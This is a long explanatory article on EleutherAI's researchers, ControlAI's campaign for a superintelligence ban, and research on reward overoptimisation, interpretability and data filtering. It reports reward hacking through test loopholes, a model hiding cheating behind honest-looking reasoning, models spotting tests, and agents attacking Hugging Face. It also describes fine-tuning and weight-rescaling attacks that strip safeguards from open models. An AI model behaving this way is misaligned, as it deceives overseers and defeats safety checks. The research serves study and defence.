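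ControlAI says it has briefed over 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024, along with the British prime minister's office. Over 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign. That is nearly 9% of the roughly 1,400 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament and about 7% of the roughly 450 members of Canada's. The British supporters come from several parties and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

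Outside reporting confirms part of this. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that scores of British parliamentarians had joined the call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. The number of briefings is ControlAI's own figure. Many supporters signed when the campaign was asking for regulation, so it is unclear how many want a prohibition. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, endorsed the campaign and called for an international agreement that covers the risks of superintelligence, which could mean a ban or something weaker.

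### Leahy's move and the autumn of 2026

In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was winding down after about four years and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. The critics had predicted trouble with Conjecture's products, but not that its founder would turn to campaigning. They had also feared that Conjecture might join the companies training the largest models, which it never did.

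Leahy's case for a ban does not depend on any technical plan working first. He has written against proposals for building a "safe" superintelligence, and on the Modern CTO Podcast he discussed why an outright ban might be safer than pretending to understand such a system. Cognitive emulation was meant as a step towards solving alignment, and a ban would leave more time for it or any other method.

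He started his new job shortly before American politicians became much more interested in the subject. ControlAI supported a bipartisan House bill that became known as the kill switch bill, which supporters compared to fitting brakes. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights, for investigators.

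On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He introduced the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. Leahy welcomed it as the first American bill to propose such a ban and wrote that ControlAI had worked for years on how to prevent extinction. A few days later he said in the press that AI models had been caught doing things they had been told not to do, and asked whether some of those acts were crimes.

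There is little public evidence that ControlAI was responsible for the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, mentions Sanders's meetings with experts and endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not ControlAI. Sanders also had reasons of his own after the summer's incidents. ControlAI's briefings may have prepared some lawmakers to take the idea seriously, but that would be hard to prove or disprove.

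Besides banning superintelligence, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

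### The arguments over prohibition

The argument for prohibition starts from the limits of testing. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026), written for ControlAI's newsletter, argues that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Testing also requires running the model. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, and OpenAI later said many were in training, so a ban only on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped them.

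Opponents can answer that no test proves any complicated product harmless. Regulators approve medicines on good evidence and keep monitoring them afterwards, and they could do the same with AI. Someone may find a method of control within ten years even though nobody has one today, and researchers may need to work with more capable systems to find it. Supporters of a ban reply that a bad medicine harms some of the people who take it before the regulator withdraws it, whereas people might not get a second chance if a superintelligence escaped control. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such an escape is, and expert estimates range from negligible to very high.

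The most common objection concerns China. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans might lose their lead without being any safer. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when that would be true. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of building an uncontrollable system over some period, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

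If a ban stops three of them and the other two continue as before, the risk falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the other two hurry and the risk from each rises to 20%, the total is 36%, so the ban achieves little. At 25% each, the total is 44%, and the ban makes things worse. Stopping all five would remove the risk in this model. The effect of a ban therefore depends largely on whether the remaining developers would speed up or slow down once the Americans had stopped.

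Sanders accepts that the countries would have to cooperate, and points to the nuclear treaties that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Neither government would want to be overthrown by its own machine, so such an agreement would not have to rest on trust. Inspection would be harder than it was for missiles, which inspectors could count, because they would have to find a training run among the many legitimate uses of the same chips. Large runs are easier to notice because they need big data centres and a lot of electricity, at least until better methods reduce the computing required.

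A ban also has to define what it forbids, and its supporters do not all use the same definition.

| Source | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation |
| Sanders and Casar, first test | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
| Sanders and Casar, second test | AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

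ControlAI's definition describes something nobody has built, but the bill's first test might cover models already on sale. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. A court might have to decide whether OpenAI must therefore destroy it. Supporters can reply that legislators refine definitions as a bill moves forward, and that the second test addresses the danger directly. But to apply the second test, someone still has to establish that a model could overthrow a government before it tries.

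Opponents also argue that a very capable AI might find treatments for diseases that kill millions of people a year, and that a ban would delay those treatments, or prevent them if it were permanent. ControlAI answers that specialised AI for science and medicine could continue, which resembles Conjecture's earlier view that narrow, predictable components can do valuable work. If that view is right, a ban would give up much less than its opponents think. Conjecture did not show that it is right, but the company was small, so its failure is weak evidence either way.

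Both sides also have political arguments. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill is unlikely to pass a Congress that Republicans control and that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Effort spent on it might have gone into reporting requirements or outside audits with a better chance of passing. Campaigners for a ban can respond that demanding one may make the milder rules look moderate, even if few people will agree to it today. They also fear that a company will treat passing an audit as permission to continue. ControlAI has so far supported the kill switch bill while arguing that only prohibition would be enough.

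## Where the early EleutherAI researchers went

Leahy went from a Discord server to a company and then to a campaign group, but his path may not be typical of EleutherAI's early members. When he stepped down in March 2023, EleutherAI called itself a "launch point, stepping stone, and template" for its members and for new organisations. If it also led people into AI safety, its early researchers should have ended up in that field. Famous examples would be easy to find, so it is fairer to check a fixed list of people.

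The Pile paper (Gao et al.) had 12 authors, and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper (Black et al.) had 17. Seven people worked on both, for 22 distinct authors in total.

### Nine careers out of 22

The table sorts nine of the 22 by their latest known post.

| Destination | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 3 | Leo Gao, Ben Wang and Jason Phang, all at OpenAI |
| EleutherAI itself | 2 | Stella Biderman, Shivanshu Purohit |
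| Another non-profit | 2 | Connor Leahy (Conjecture, then ControlAI), Charles Foster (Finetune, then METR) |
| Government institute | 1 | Sid Black (Conjecture, then the UK AI Security Institute) |
| Start-up or other company | 1 | Travis Hoppe (US government, then GroundVue) |
| University | 0 | |

The count leaves out the other 13 authors: Quentin Anthony, Laurence Golding, Eric Hallahan, Horace He, Kyle McDonell, Noa Nabeshima, Michael Pieler, USVSN Sai Prashanth, Shawn Presser, Laria Reynolds, Anish Thite, Jonathan Tow and Samuel Weinbach. Their absence from the table doesn't mean they left AI. The nine who are counted are not a representative sample, because they include all three founders and two of the people who ran the new institute. The share of all 22 authors who went to a frontier lab could be anywhere from 14% (3 of 22), if none of the other 13 did, to 73% (16 of 22), if all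 of them did.

The positions given for Purohit and Wang come from EleutherAI's own accounts of early 2023, and either may have changed jobs since. NYU Center for Data Science's *Jason Phang* lists Phang's doctorate but no current employer. LLMpeople's *Jason Phang*, a third-party directory entry last reviewed in March 2026, places him at OpenAI and connects him with its safety report on the o1 model.

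Hoppe worked for the US government both before and after he co-wrote the Pile, so a simple count of where researchers went could wrongly suggest that he moved from EleutherAI into public service. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he had been a data scientist at the National Institutes of Health since 2016 and joined the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in early 2020, months before EleutherAI's Discord server existed. He later spent a year at the White House science office and became the CDC's acting chief AI officer. He now works at GroundVue, which analyses public meetings for city and county leaders, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. None of these jobs is in safety research, and he would probably have had much the same career without the server.

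Foster led AI research and development at Finetune, a company that made products for the testing and assessment industry, and contributed to EleutherAI in his free time, according to METR's *Charles Foster*. He now works on policy at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. His job at Finetune also involved testing, though of people, so it is hard to know how much EleutherAI influenced his move.

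### Leo Gao and the reward that keeps rising

Gao joined OpenAI in 2022 to continue what EleutherAI called "his alignment research agenda". That October he published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* with John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. It measured what happens when RLHF trains a model to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose that a good ordinary answer is worth 2 points to people and that the reward model also gives it 2. A strange answer, perhaps a paragraph of flattery, is worth −1 to people, but the reward model has never seen anything like it and gives it 4. If the trained model produces the strange answer with probability p and the good one otherwise, the averages are

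reward model's score = 2(1 − p) + 4p = 2 + 2p

true quality = 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

At p = 0.5, the reward model's score has risen from 2 to 3, while the true quality has fallen from 2 to 0.5. Early in training, p is close to zero and most updates improve the ordinary answers, so both scores rise together. They diverge later, when no real improvements remain.

To measure this with real models, Gao and his co-authors would have needed people to judge a huge number of answers. They used a stand-in:

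1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human choices, played the part of the people. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

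They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. When they trained it by reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α sets how much the first steps help and β how quickly the gain wears off. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By d = 7.4 it is back to zero and then goes negative, so the model is worse than before training. Throughout this the proxy's own score can go on rising.

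They also tried generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, which requires no training. The same pattern appeared with a slightly different curve, d(α − βd). This method moves the model slowly, since its KL divergence is only ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

Larger proxies delayed the decline and raised the peak, and α and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size that researchers could predict the peak for untested sizes. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Surprisingly, the KL penalty that RLHF developers normally use did not raise the best gold score at a given distance. In these experiments, it worked much like stopping training early.

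The curves depend on how well the gold model stands in for people's preferences. It is a neural network trained in the same way as the proxies, and people's preferences may be harder to imitate, in which case real training would go wrong sooner. Still, Huang and colleagues found the same failure by accident, using ordinary training code, when a Pythia model wrote summaries without spaces.

At OpenAI, Gao also co-wrote *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones to study how people might supervise systems that know more than they do. His study of sparse autoencoders followed in 2024.

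### Models built with readable circuits

In November 2025 Gao and five co-authors published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangling them afterward with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic had earlier tried this by limiting how many neurons fired at once. Gao's team instead limited the connections between neurons, which left each neuron few ways to take part in unrelated computations. After every training step, their program set all but the largest weights to zero, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

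They trained these models on Python code and gave them small tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, replacing each deleted part with its average value. What remained was the circuit. The one for quotation marks can be followed by hand:

1. An early neuron fires on any quotation mark.
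2. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies over the value of the second.
4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those the team found in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Understanding a circuit also let the team predict its mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, so a longer list diluted the signal and the model closed too few brackets.

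The team estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing of an ordinary model with the same ability, so nobody will build a commercial chatbot this way. They also could not keep the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training a small sparse model to match part of a large ordinary one may be more useful, but they had only early results. OpenAI has released code for studying the circuits, and SourcePulse's *Leo Gao* lists it among Gao's bookmarked projects, next to the code Wang wrote for GPT-J.

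### Sid Black at the AI Security Institute

Black left Conjecture for AISI, a British government institute. AISI's *Sid Black* lists him as a research engineer. According to MATS's *Sid Black*, he built autonomy evaluations there, which test whether AI agents could do dangerous things without human help, and was interested in tests that examine a model's internals as well as its replies. His more recent work, with the institute's Model Transparency team, is again on open models.

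In 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on its programming exercises also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Outsiders had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training exercises, so they could not tell whether this was true of language models in general. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with public tools and public models, the Allen Institute's fully open Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

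They set programming problems with three deliberate loopholes that let a model pass the tests without solving the problem. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the model first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded passing the tests.

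With the loopholes in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most settings. With the invented documents alone, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. The team then gave the cheating models six tests of misbehaviour and averaged the rates. This table covers the Olmo models trained on the documents. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model and run | Average over six tests | Rate on "Frame Colleague" | Share of the average due to that test |
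|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 84% |
| 7 billion, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 65% |
| 32 billion, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 66% |
| 32 billion, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 44% |

In the first run, the team reported rates of 2.5%, 5.5%, 4.0% and 65% on four tests. These add up to 77%, which divided by six gives 12.8%, so the other two tests must have found almost nothing. A model that becomes broadly malicious should do badly on all the tests, but this one mostly failed a single test. The smaller Olmo also misbehaved slightly more after the team trained it in the same way with the loopholes closed, which makes its result less certain. Golechha and colleagues acknowledged that the cheating was consistent but the misalignment was not.

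They also found that a high KL penalty made the larger Olmo more likely to work towards an honest solution in its written reasoning and then cheat anyway, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the cheating.

The team published the models, data and exercises, but not the training code, which depended on the institute's internal systems. Another release on Black's LessWrong page is *vLLM-Lens*, an institute tool that reads and alters a model's activations as it generates text. It works on models with up to a trillion parameters, and in the institute's own tests it was 8 times faster than the usual library and nearly 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular interpretability tool. The developers ran those tests on the cluster they had tuned it for, so others may see a smaller gain. In 2022 Black, who is now a safety researcher outside the big companies, had released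 GPT-NeoX-20B with colleagues, partly to give such researchers something to study.

### What EleutherAI lost

Gao and Black both kept publishing. EleutherAI wrote in 2023 that Gao still took part in the server's alignment discussions, and Leahy promised to be around for chat and advice. Katherine Crowson kept working with EleutherAI members while at Stability AI, although research on image generation gradually left the server.

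With many of its alignment researchers at Conjecture and OpenAI, EleutherAI said it was badly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability. Its plans for 2023 still included a project to study reward tampering in an open-source game engine. But the loss of those researchers helps explain why its best-known safety work since then has been about the internal workings of language models.

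EleutherAI replaced the people who left faster than it replaced that line of research. Biderman and Jonathan Tow met new collaborators through BigScience, including Hailey Schoelkopf, who became one of the main authors of Pythia and the evaluation harness. Some of the newcomers also left, including Hoagy Cunningham, who was writing for Anthropic by 2024.

### Would they have been hired anyway?

For several of the nine, the answer is probably yes. Phang had worked as a quantitative researcher at the investment firm AQR before his doctorate at NYU, a common route into a frontier lab. Underline's *Jason Phang* shows that he was also a research lead at EleutherAI during his doctorate, which must have helped. Hoppe already had a career. Companies were also keen to hire people who could train large models, as Biderman's job offers showed.

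But the idea that these researchers would have been hired anyway explains why they found paid work better than it explains why they chose alignment. *Alignment Research @ EleutherAI* describes how the server's one alignment channel grew into many, until alignment became the main concern of much of the leadership and all the founders left to work on it full-time. This could plausibly have changed what a group of programmers wanted to do. However, the account is EleutherAI's own, and the channel may have attracted people already interested in alignment as much as it created that interest.

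The server also let people show employers what they could do. An employer could read Wang's code for GPT-J before speaking to him, which matters most for people without a well-known university or company on their CV. Wes Brown, who is not on the list of 22, is an example. He knew high-performance computing, came across GPT-Neo while looking for a storytelling program, and helped with the network used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. He told EleutherAI that this had led to his career, which is in machine-learning infrastructure rather than safety.

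Conjecture is a better case for a pipeline, because Leahy and Black had worked together on the server and founded the company themselves. An EA Forum page overstates the link, however, by saying that Conjecture's founders and early staff were "mostly former members of EleutherAI". The company's own announcement had counted independent researchers along with the former EleutherAI members.

Of the nine, Gao, Black, Leahy and Foster went into safety research, testing or campaigning elsewhere, and Biderman and Purohit stayed to run an institute centred on interpretability. Six of nine is a high proportion for volunteers who set out to copy GPT-3, even allowing for who is on the list. Working out how much of this EleutherAI caused would require a comparison group, such as equally skilled people who read the channels in 2021 but never joined a project. They are hard to find without a membership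 list.

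## Openness and secrecy in EleutherAI and its successors

Leahy and Black left EleutherAI, where anyone could read the research on the group's server, to work at Conjecture. Their new company would dismiss staff for deliberately leaking its research. Both groups worried about where AI was heading, but they drew different conclusions about what to publish.

### The 2021 argument for release

According to InfoQ (2021), Leahy responded to concerns about misuse by posting EleutherAI's justification for releasing its models. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* begins with safety research. Interpretability researchers need the weights, and some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, become noticeable only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI thought models of that size were safe enough to study, and that researchers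 should do so before anyone built dangerous ones.

EleutherAI also argued that secrecy had already failed. It claimed that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 happened when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple design worked if it was large enough. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best, and EleutherAI listed six other large models that companies and institutes had already built. It assumed that nearly all the harm would come from a few very capable actors, who could train their own models. Leahy told VentureBeat that the spread of such models was part of an "inevitable trend" that EleutherAI's decision would not meaningfully change.

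Finally, EleutherAI addressed disinformation, arguing that troll farms were already cheap and comparing language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with. It suspected that companies kept their models behind paid services partly because this cost them little and looked responsible.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, 50,000 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B has. But this limit could hardly affect a group whose aim was to copy models that companies had already built.

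### How the premises held up

EleutherAI was right that other developers would catch up with GPT-3. But a company that builds a model doesn't have to publish it, and about two years passed before anyone released an open model of GPT-3's size. Secrecy also slowed EleutherAI's volunteers somewhat. One outside estimate is that if OpenAI had published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have been ready two months earlier (with a range of one to six months) and Meta's copy of GPT-3 two weeks earlier (one to six weeks). The ranges are wide, but they fit EleutherAI's claim that secrecy does little to stop well-funded organisations, though not its claim that "just about anyone" could do the same.

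If open models were inevitable, EleutherAI's releases, like trlX, could only have made them available sooner. GPT-J came out about a year before the first open models of GPT-3's size.

The claim that safety researchers needed open models has held up well. Biderman told the US Senate that keeping models like GPT-3 private had held back research on their capabilities, limitations and biases. The work on Pythia, the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders supports her. Much of that work used small models, so it is a better argument for publishing small, well-documented models than for publishing the largest one possible. Some research needs larger models, such as Black's study of models that cheat on programming problems.

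The best-known misuse of an EleutherAI model came in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on millions of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for hateful and extremist content. The result, GPT-4chan, imitated the board's racism and conspiracy theories. Kilcher then had a program post the model's output on the board without telling users that it was machine-generated. He also put the model on Hugging Face, which restricted and then disabled access to it. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning the experiment.

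Kilcher needed open weights to do this freely, because OpenAI could have closed the account of a customer who tried it with GPT-3. Hugging Face could block its own copy of GPT-4chan, but it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. But the board had plenty of hateful posts before Kilcher arrived, which fits EleutherAI's argument about disinformation. GPT-4chan is weak evidence about the most serious misuse, because a competent propagandist, unlike Kilcher, would not publicise what they had done.

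### Conjecture's infohazard policy

On 29 July 2022, Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, the rules its staff followed for dangerous information. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, such as code that trains networks faster, and leaves out matters that would merely embarrass the company. Staff also had to avoid revealing that Conjecture used, or was even interested in, a technique that other researchers had already published, because that could draw attention to the technique.

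| Level | Who may know | How staff handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named in an access document | They may tell colleagues that they work on something secret, but nothing more |
| Private | Chosen groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | They do not publish it or post it on forums |
| Public | Everyone | They still use discretion, since nobody can take it back |

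Conjecture counted the public channels of EleutherAI's server as public, so its staff could not discuss secret or private work there.

The leader of each new project chose its secrecy level together with the "infohazard coordinator", Leahy. If he was unavailable, the job passed to Alfour, then Black, then Shimi. Anyone could ask to make a project secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Staff were to start any technical or conceptual project as secret if it could conceivably make AI more capable. A private project could become public only if all its members agreed and a strong majority of trusted outsiders then approved. Conjecture was considering people such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as the outsiders but had not confirmed anyone.

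Conjecture kept secrets even from its own staff because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. The arithmetic is the same as for the steps of a long task. If each of 30 people is 99%, 95% or 90% likely to keep a secret, the chances that all of them do are

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%, 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% and 0.90³⁰ ≈ 4%.

Conjecture hoped that publishing the policy would make it accountable and help organisations trust one another with sensitive research. It also asked readers for improvements. One reader objected that the document explained how to handle dangerous ideas but, beyond five examples, gave little help in recognising them. The policy gave Leahy a lot of power. Deliberate leaks meant dismissal, and he alone could decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect, in which case Alfour would decide.

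Conjecture's information-sharing policy reversed EleutherAI's public-by-default rule. Conjecture told staff to share secret and private information by word of mouth and keep it out of writing where possible.

### Why Leahy changed the default

Before the policy came out, Leahy said EleutherAI had struggled to contain dangerous information on an open server. He expected that serious alignment work would almost inevitably produce ideas for making AI more capable. Publishing can't be undone, so he wanted researchers to have time to decide before an idea spread. He also pointed out that EleutherAI had never promised to publish everything, and said it did well at holding back some discoveries. Conjecture would keep its models private by default but might release some after consulting outside researchers.

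Leahy's shift from openness at EleutherAI to secrecy at Conjecture was smaller than it looks. In 2019, before he helped found EleutherAI, he decided not to release his copy of GPT-2 after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. Both EleutherAI's 2021 argument for openness and Conjecture's 2022 secrecy policy also assume that the most valuable thing a competitor can learn is that a method works. EleutherAI argued from this that hiding GPT-3 was pointless once OpenAI had published the paper, while Conjecture argued for silence about methods whose value others had not yet noticed.

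### Belrose's case for openness and Apollo's practice

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI takes the opposite view, that openness improves safety work. In 2023 she argued publicly against a pause in AI development, partly because alignment researchers learn which methods work by trying them on capable models. Her work on the tuned lens depended on comparing several families of open models. Openness also lets outsiders correct mistakes, as Lesci and colleagues did for Pythia. It also saves them from rewriting unpublished code, which researchers replicating Conjecture's work had to do.

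Leahy could answer that none of these findings would have made a dangerous model much easier to build, so a good secrecy policy would have allowed their publication. The disagreement therefore depends on how often safety research also improves capabilities. RLHF is evidence for Leahy's view, because it came out of work on aligning AI with human preferences and then made chatbots commercially useful. Sparse autoencoders have so far been far more useful to researchers than in products, which supports Belrose's view.

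Apollo is less open than EleutherAI but more open than Conjecture. It publishes its methods and results, including unflattering ones about named companies' models, but withholds what those companies share in confidence, as in its pilot with OpenAI. Its clearest restrictions come from the companies that give it access, whereas Conjecture kept secrets to avoid speeding up AI.

| | EleutherAI | Conjecture, 2022 | Apollo |
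|---|---|---|---|
| Project discussion | Public by default | Secret if the work might advance capabilities | Internal |
| Models | Publishes weights, data and code | Keeps its models private by default | Mostly tests other organisations' models |
| Who decides on exceptions | Members, guided by community norms | The project leader and Leahy | Apollo, within terms agreed with each company |

### Copyright and the Common Pile

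EleutherAI also published its training data, the Pile, so writers and publishers could see what it contained. In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used takedown notices to remove Books3, a part of the Pile made up of about 108 GB of books taken from a piracy site. By 2024 the whole Pile was gone from its original site, although copies still circulated on file-sharing services. That year three authors filed a class action against Anthropic over its use of pirated books, and journalists reported that Apple, Nvidia and Anthropic had trained on the Pile's YouTube subtitles. YouTube said that scraping the subtitles broke its terms of service.

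Because EleutherAI documented the Pile, it was easier to criticise than companies that described their data vaguely or not at all. It later named the risk of copyright lawsuits as one reason companies don't reveal how they pretrain their models. Developers may conclude from the Pile's history that documenting their data is a mistake, which would make research on training data harder.

In June 2025 EleutherAI released the Common Pile with Hugging Face, the AI company Poolside, the Library of Congress and over two dozen researchers at 14 institutions. It contains 8 TB of text, about nine times as much as the Pile, all of it in the public domain or under licences that permit training on it. The team could not fully automate the work, so people checked and labelled sources by hand. Models trained on the Common Pile performed about as well as Llama 2, which Meta had released two years earlier.

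A developer can train a useful model without pirated books, but openly licensed text may not be enough for a frontier model. Using it may not remove every legal question either, because many open licences require credit to the author, which chatbots rarely give.

### Deep Ignorance: removing dangerous biology before training

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Biderman proposed removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model would never learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a joint study by EleutherAI, the UK AISI and Oxford, tested this approach.

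They trained models from scratch with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design as Pythia. Each saw 550 billion tokens, mainly from DCLM, a public collection of web pages, with the last 50 billion richer in scientific text. Only the filtering differed:

1. A program looked for about 6,000 terms typical of research on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of them, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
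2. The strong filter discarded all the others. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a small trained classifier to rescue harmless documents.

Even the version of the filter that used the most computing added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. To test the models, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about knowledge related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the team dropped any question that three other models could answer without seeing the question itself. In a second version of the test, the program scored each answer separately, so the model could not compare the options.

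| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| No filter, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

Circuit breaking is a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on forbidden topics. Its scores come from the page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, one of the 18 models EleutherAI published.

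The filtered models scored close to chance when the program scored each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points, and the strong filter removed only 7.6 of those points, or about 42%. The remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks or from biology text that passed the filter. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge, so it is hard to tell from these scores what filtering would do to a much more capable model.

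The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers from the WMDP project, including those used to write its questions. Training covered 305 million tokens in two passes through the papers, ran for up to 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one, while circuit breaking soon stopped working. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but did not help the filtered models.

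In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This is too strong, because the model's scores rose. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, more carefully claims that the model resists tampering, not that it is robust to it. Attacking the model through further training took very little hardware and about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect good data to be an attacker's main obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

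Filtering has other limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the team put the relevant abstract in front of each question, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence survived fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker who can find the text could also read it without a model, so the extra danger may be small.
- **Harmful behaviour.** Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.
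- **Reasoning.** A reader of *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a page of short posts by the lead author, objected that a capable model might reconstruct the missing facts from general science. This is a stronger objection to future models than to the ones in the study.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores, perhaps by familiarising them with the subject. EleutherAI released the models and code but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. Withholding the dataset was an exception to EleutherAI's usual openness, and Conjecture would also have recommended it under its own policy.

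### The dispute over open weights in late 2026

EleutherAI's 2021 argument for open release relied on GPT-3 having done no catastrophic harm. That reasoning is weaker now. In 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones. A closed model may also have done little harm because its developer monitors every conversation, which nobody can do in the same way for an open copy.

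Much of the technical argument is now about whether filtering training data can make up for this. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. It also warns that this trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn from the few dangerous passages that filtering misses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins made models worse on viruses without hurting them on other proteins, again with a larger effect in larger models. It still describes protecting open models as an unsolved problem.

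The most serious challenge came in October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked EleutherAI's filtered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A transformer's attention layers multiply numbers called queries by numbers called keys. An attacker can multiply all the query weights by 8 and divide all the key weights by 8, which leaves the model's behavior unchanged but alters how it learns. For example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 become 16 and 0.375, and their product is still 6. In ordinary gradient descent, the key changes in proportion to the query. With a step size of 0.01, the key moves by 0.02 before rescaling, which raises the product by 0.04. After rescaling it moves by 0.16, which raises the product by 2.56, or 64 times as much.

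Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

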